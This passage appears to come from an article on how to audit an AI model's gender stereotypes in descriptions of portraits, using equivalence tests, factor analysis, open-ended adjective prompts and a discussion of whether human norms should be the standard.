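The most useful result is the gap with an interval around it. In the invented example, an assertiveness gap of −0.06 with a standard error of 0.023 has an interval of roughly −0.11 to −0.01. The assistant probably rates women as less assertive, but the difference could be trivial or quite large.

Shrestha and colleagues also report the share of variation in the scores that gender explains, and count a model as unbiased if that share is below 1 per cent. For two groups of equal size, 1 per cent corresponds to a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. The choice of measure can change the conclusion. When they repeated an earlier study of 104 nouns, they found a similar lean towards men, but gender explained only 6 per cent of the variation, which they consider small. However, the share also depends on how much the words differ from one another, so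 adding a few words that get a "yes" for almost everyone would lower it even if the gender gap stayed the same.

They also count a gap as unbiased if it isn't statistically significant. This is risky, because a small or noisy audit will often find nothing significant. To show that a gap is negligible, an auditor can use an equivalence test. Before collecting data, the auditor chooses the largest gap that wouldn't matter, for instance 0.03. The measured gap then counts as negligible if its whole 90 per cent interval lies between −0.03 and +0.03.

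| 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −0.01 to +0.02 | Negligible |
| +0.01 to +0.02 | Real but negligible |
| −0.04 to +0.05 | Undecided |
| −0.10 to −0.04 | Real and large enough to matter |

In a t-test, the first and third rows would both be "not significant". The audit also needs enough words to make the interval narrow. With eight words, the interval in the example extends 0.038 on either side of the estimate, so the audit could never show that a gap is below 0.03. With 32 words it extends 0.021, so the audit could show this for a gap close to zero.

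The margin of 0.03 is based on a judgment about harm and can't be derived statistically. The margin should be smaller for a tool that ranks thousands of job applicants than for a toy that writes captions.

### Do the words belong together in the model's answers?

Human data can't show whether words such as "friendly" and "sociable" belong in one score for an assistant, so the auditor has to check the assistant's own answers. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that when language models answer human questionnaires, the items often group by whether they are reversed rather than by the trait they are meant to measure. High reliability doesn't rule out this problem, according to research on a well-known personality test cited in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*.

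Those studies asked models about themselves and compared one model with another. An auditor can study a single assistant's answers separately, because its judgments of hundreds of portraits provide enough data.

A quick check is to take each portrait's average "yes" for the high words of a facet and its average "yes" for the low words, before reversing anything, and correlate the two. If the assistant is responding to meaning, the correlation should be negative. In Meyer and colleagues' comparison of models, it ran from +.61 to +.81, and in people from −.69 to −.82. Their formula turns the correlation *r* into the share of systematic variation that comes from response bias:

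share = (1 + *r*) ÷ 2

A correlation of +.68 gives 84 per cent, and −.82 gives 9 per cent.

The full check is a confirmatory factor analysis that compares models with one general factor, two dimensions and four facets. The auditor should run it separately for pictures of women and pictures of men. In a pooled analysis, two unrelated words can look connected just because women score higher on both. Comparing the two analyses also shows whether each word works the same way for both genders, a test that scales used with human respondents often fail. If "friendly" and "honest" are unrelated, or one general factor fits as well as four facets, the auditor should report that instead of publishing averages that the answers don't support.

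### Keeping an open question

The auditor should also ask the assistant to describe each person in, say, ten adjectives of its own choice. Closed questions can't show that a topic comes up more often for women, as warmth did in Nicolas and Caliskan's ChatGPT results.

Open answers can also bring up unexpected topics. In *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*, ChatGPT's answers about heterosexual people stood out for words such as "average" and "normal", which would not appear on a list of warmth and competence items. The researchers grouped ChatGPT's answers by meaning without choosing topics beforehand, and their measures of fit favoured either two groups or 59. They used 59 to keep the detail, although two of those groups contained words that were similar only in form, such as those starting with "un", and nine mixed several topics.

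The extra topics helped explain the models' attitudes. The favourability of ChatGPT's answers about a group explained 24 per cent of the variation in how positively it rated groups overall, and adding all the topics raised this to 53 per cent. The rise was smaller for Mixtral (28 to 43 per cent) and Llama 3 (29 to 34 per cent). Some increase is likely whenever predictors are added to a statistical model.

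With so many possible words, some will differ between women and men by chance. The auditor can look for differences in one half of the pictures and test them on the other half.

However, an open question can't replace the closed ones. *Decoding the language of first impressions* analysed people's free descriptions of faces and found two topics, one warm and approachable and the other negative and threatening. Competence did not form a separate topic. If assistants describe faces in a similar way, an audit with only open questions might collect too few competence words to measure the gap that matters most for jobs.

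### Should people be the standard?

*Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests. It compares the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may produce a reading even though the robot has no pulse. A psychological test is valid for the population it was calibrated on, which doesn't include language models.

The objection is mainly to the claim that a model has a personality or intelligence of its own. It has less force against a trait audit, which makes a smaller claim about how an assistant describes other people. But it still applies to the assumption that the assistant's answers have a warmth dimension, so the auditor has to run the factor analysis before computing averages.

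Sühr and colleagues also want tests that a theory could fail, which is a reason to use the facets. The human data give a definite prediction for each facet, and an audit can prove it wrong. Almost any result from an ad hoc list would fit some explanation based on bias.

The objection is also a moral one. If human ratings define what is normal, an assistant that doesn't see women as less assertive has departed from the norm, yet few people would call that a fault. Human data can't show which gaps are acceptable, but they are useful for deciding which words to test, because the people who read an assistant's answers have these stereotypes and may act on them. A recruiter who reads that a candidate seems "kind but not a leader" can be influenced by that description without knowing how the model arrived at it.

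An auditor also cannot tell from a questionnaire alone what an assistant will do. Jung and colleagues, cited by Sühr and colleagues, found that models' scores on human tests of sexism, racism and morality did not carry over to their behaviour in related tasks. An audit of a hiring assistant therefore also needs to test the assistant's hiring decisions about the same pictures.
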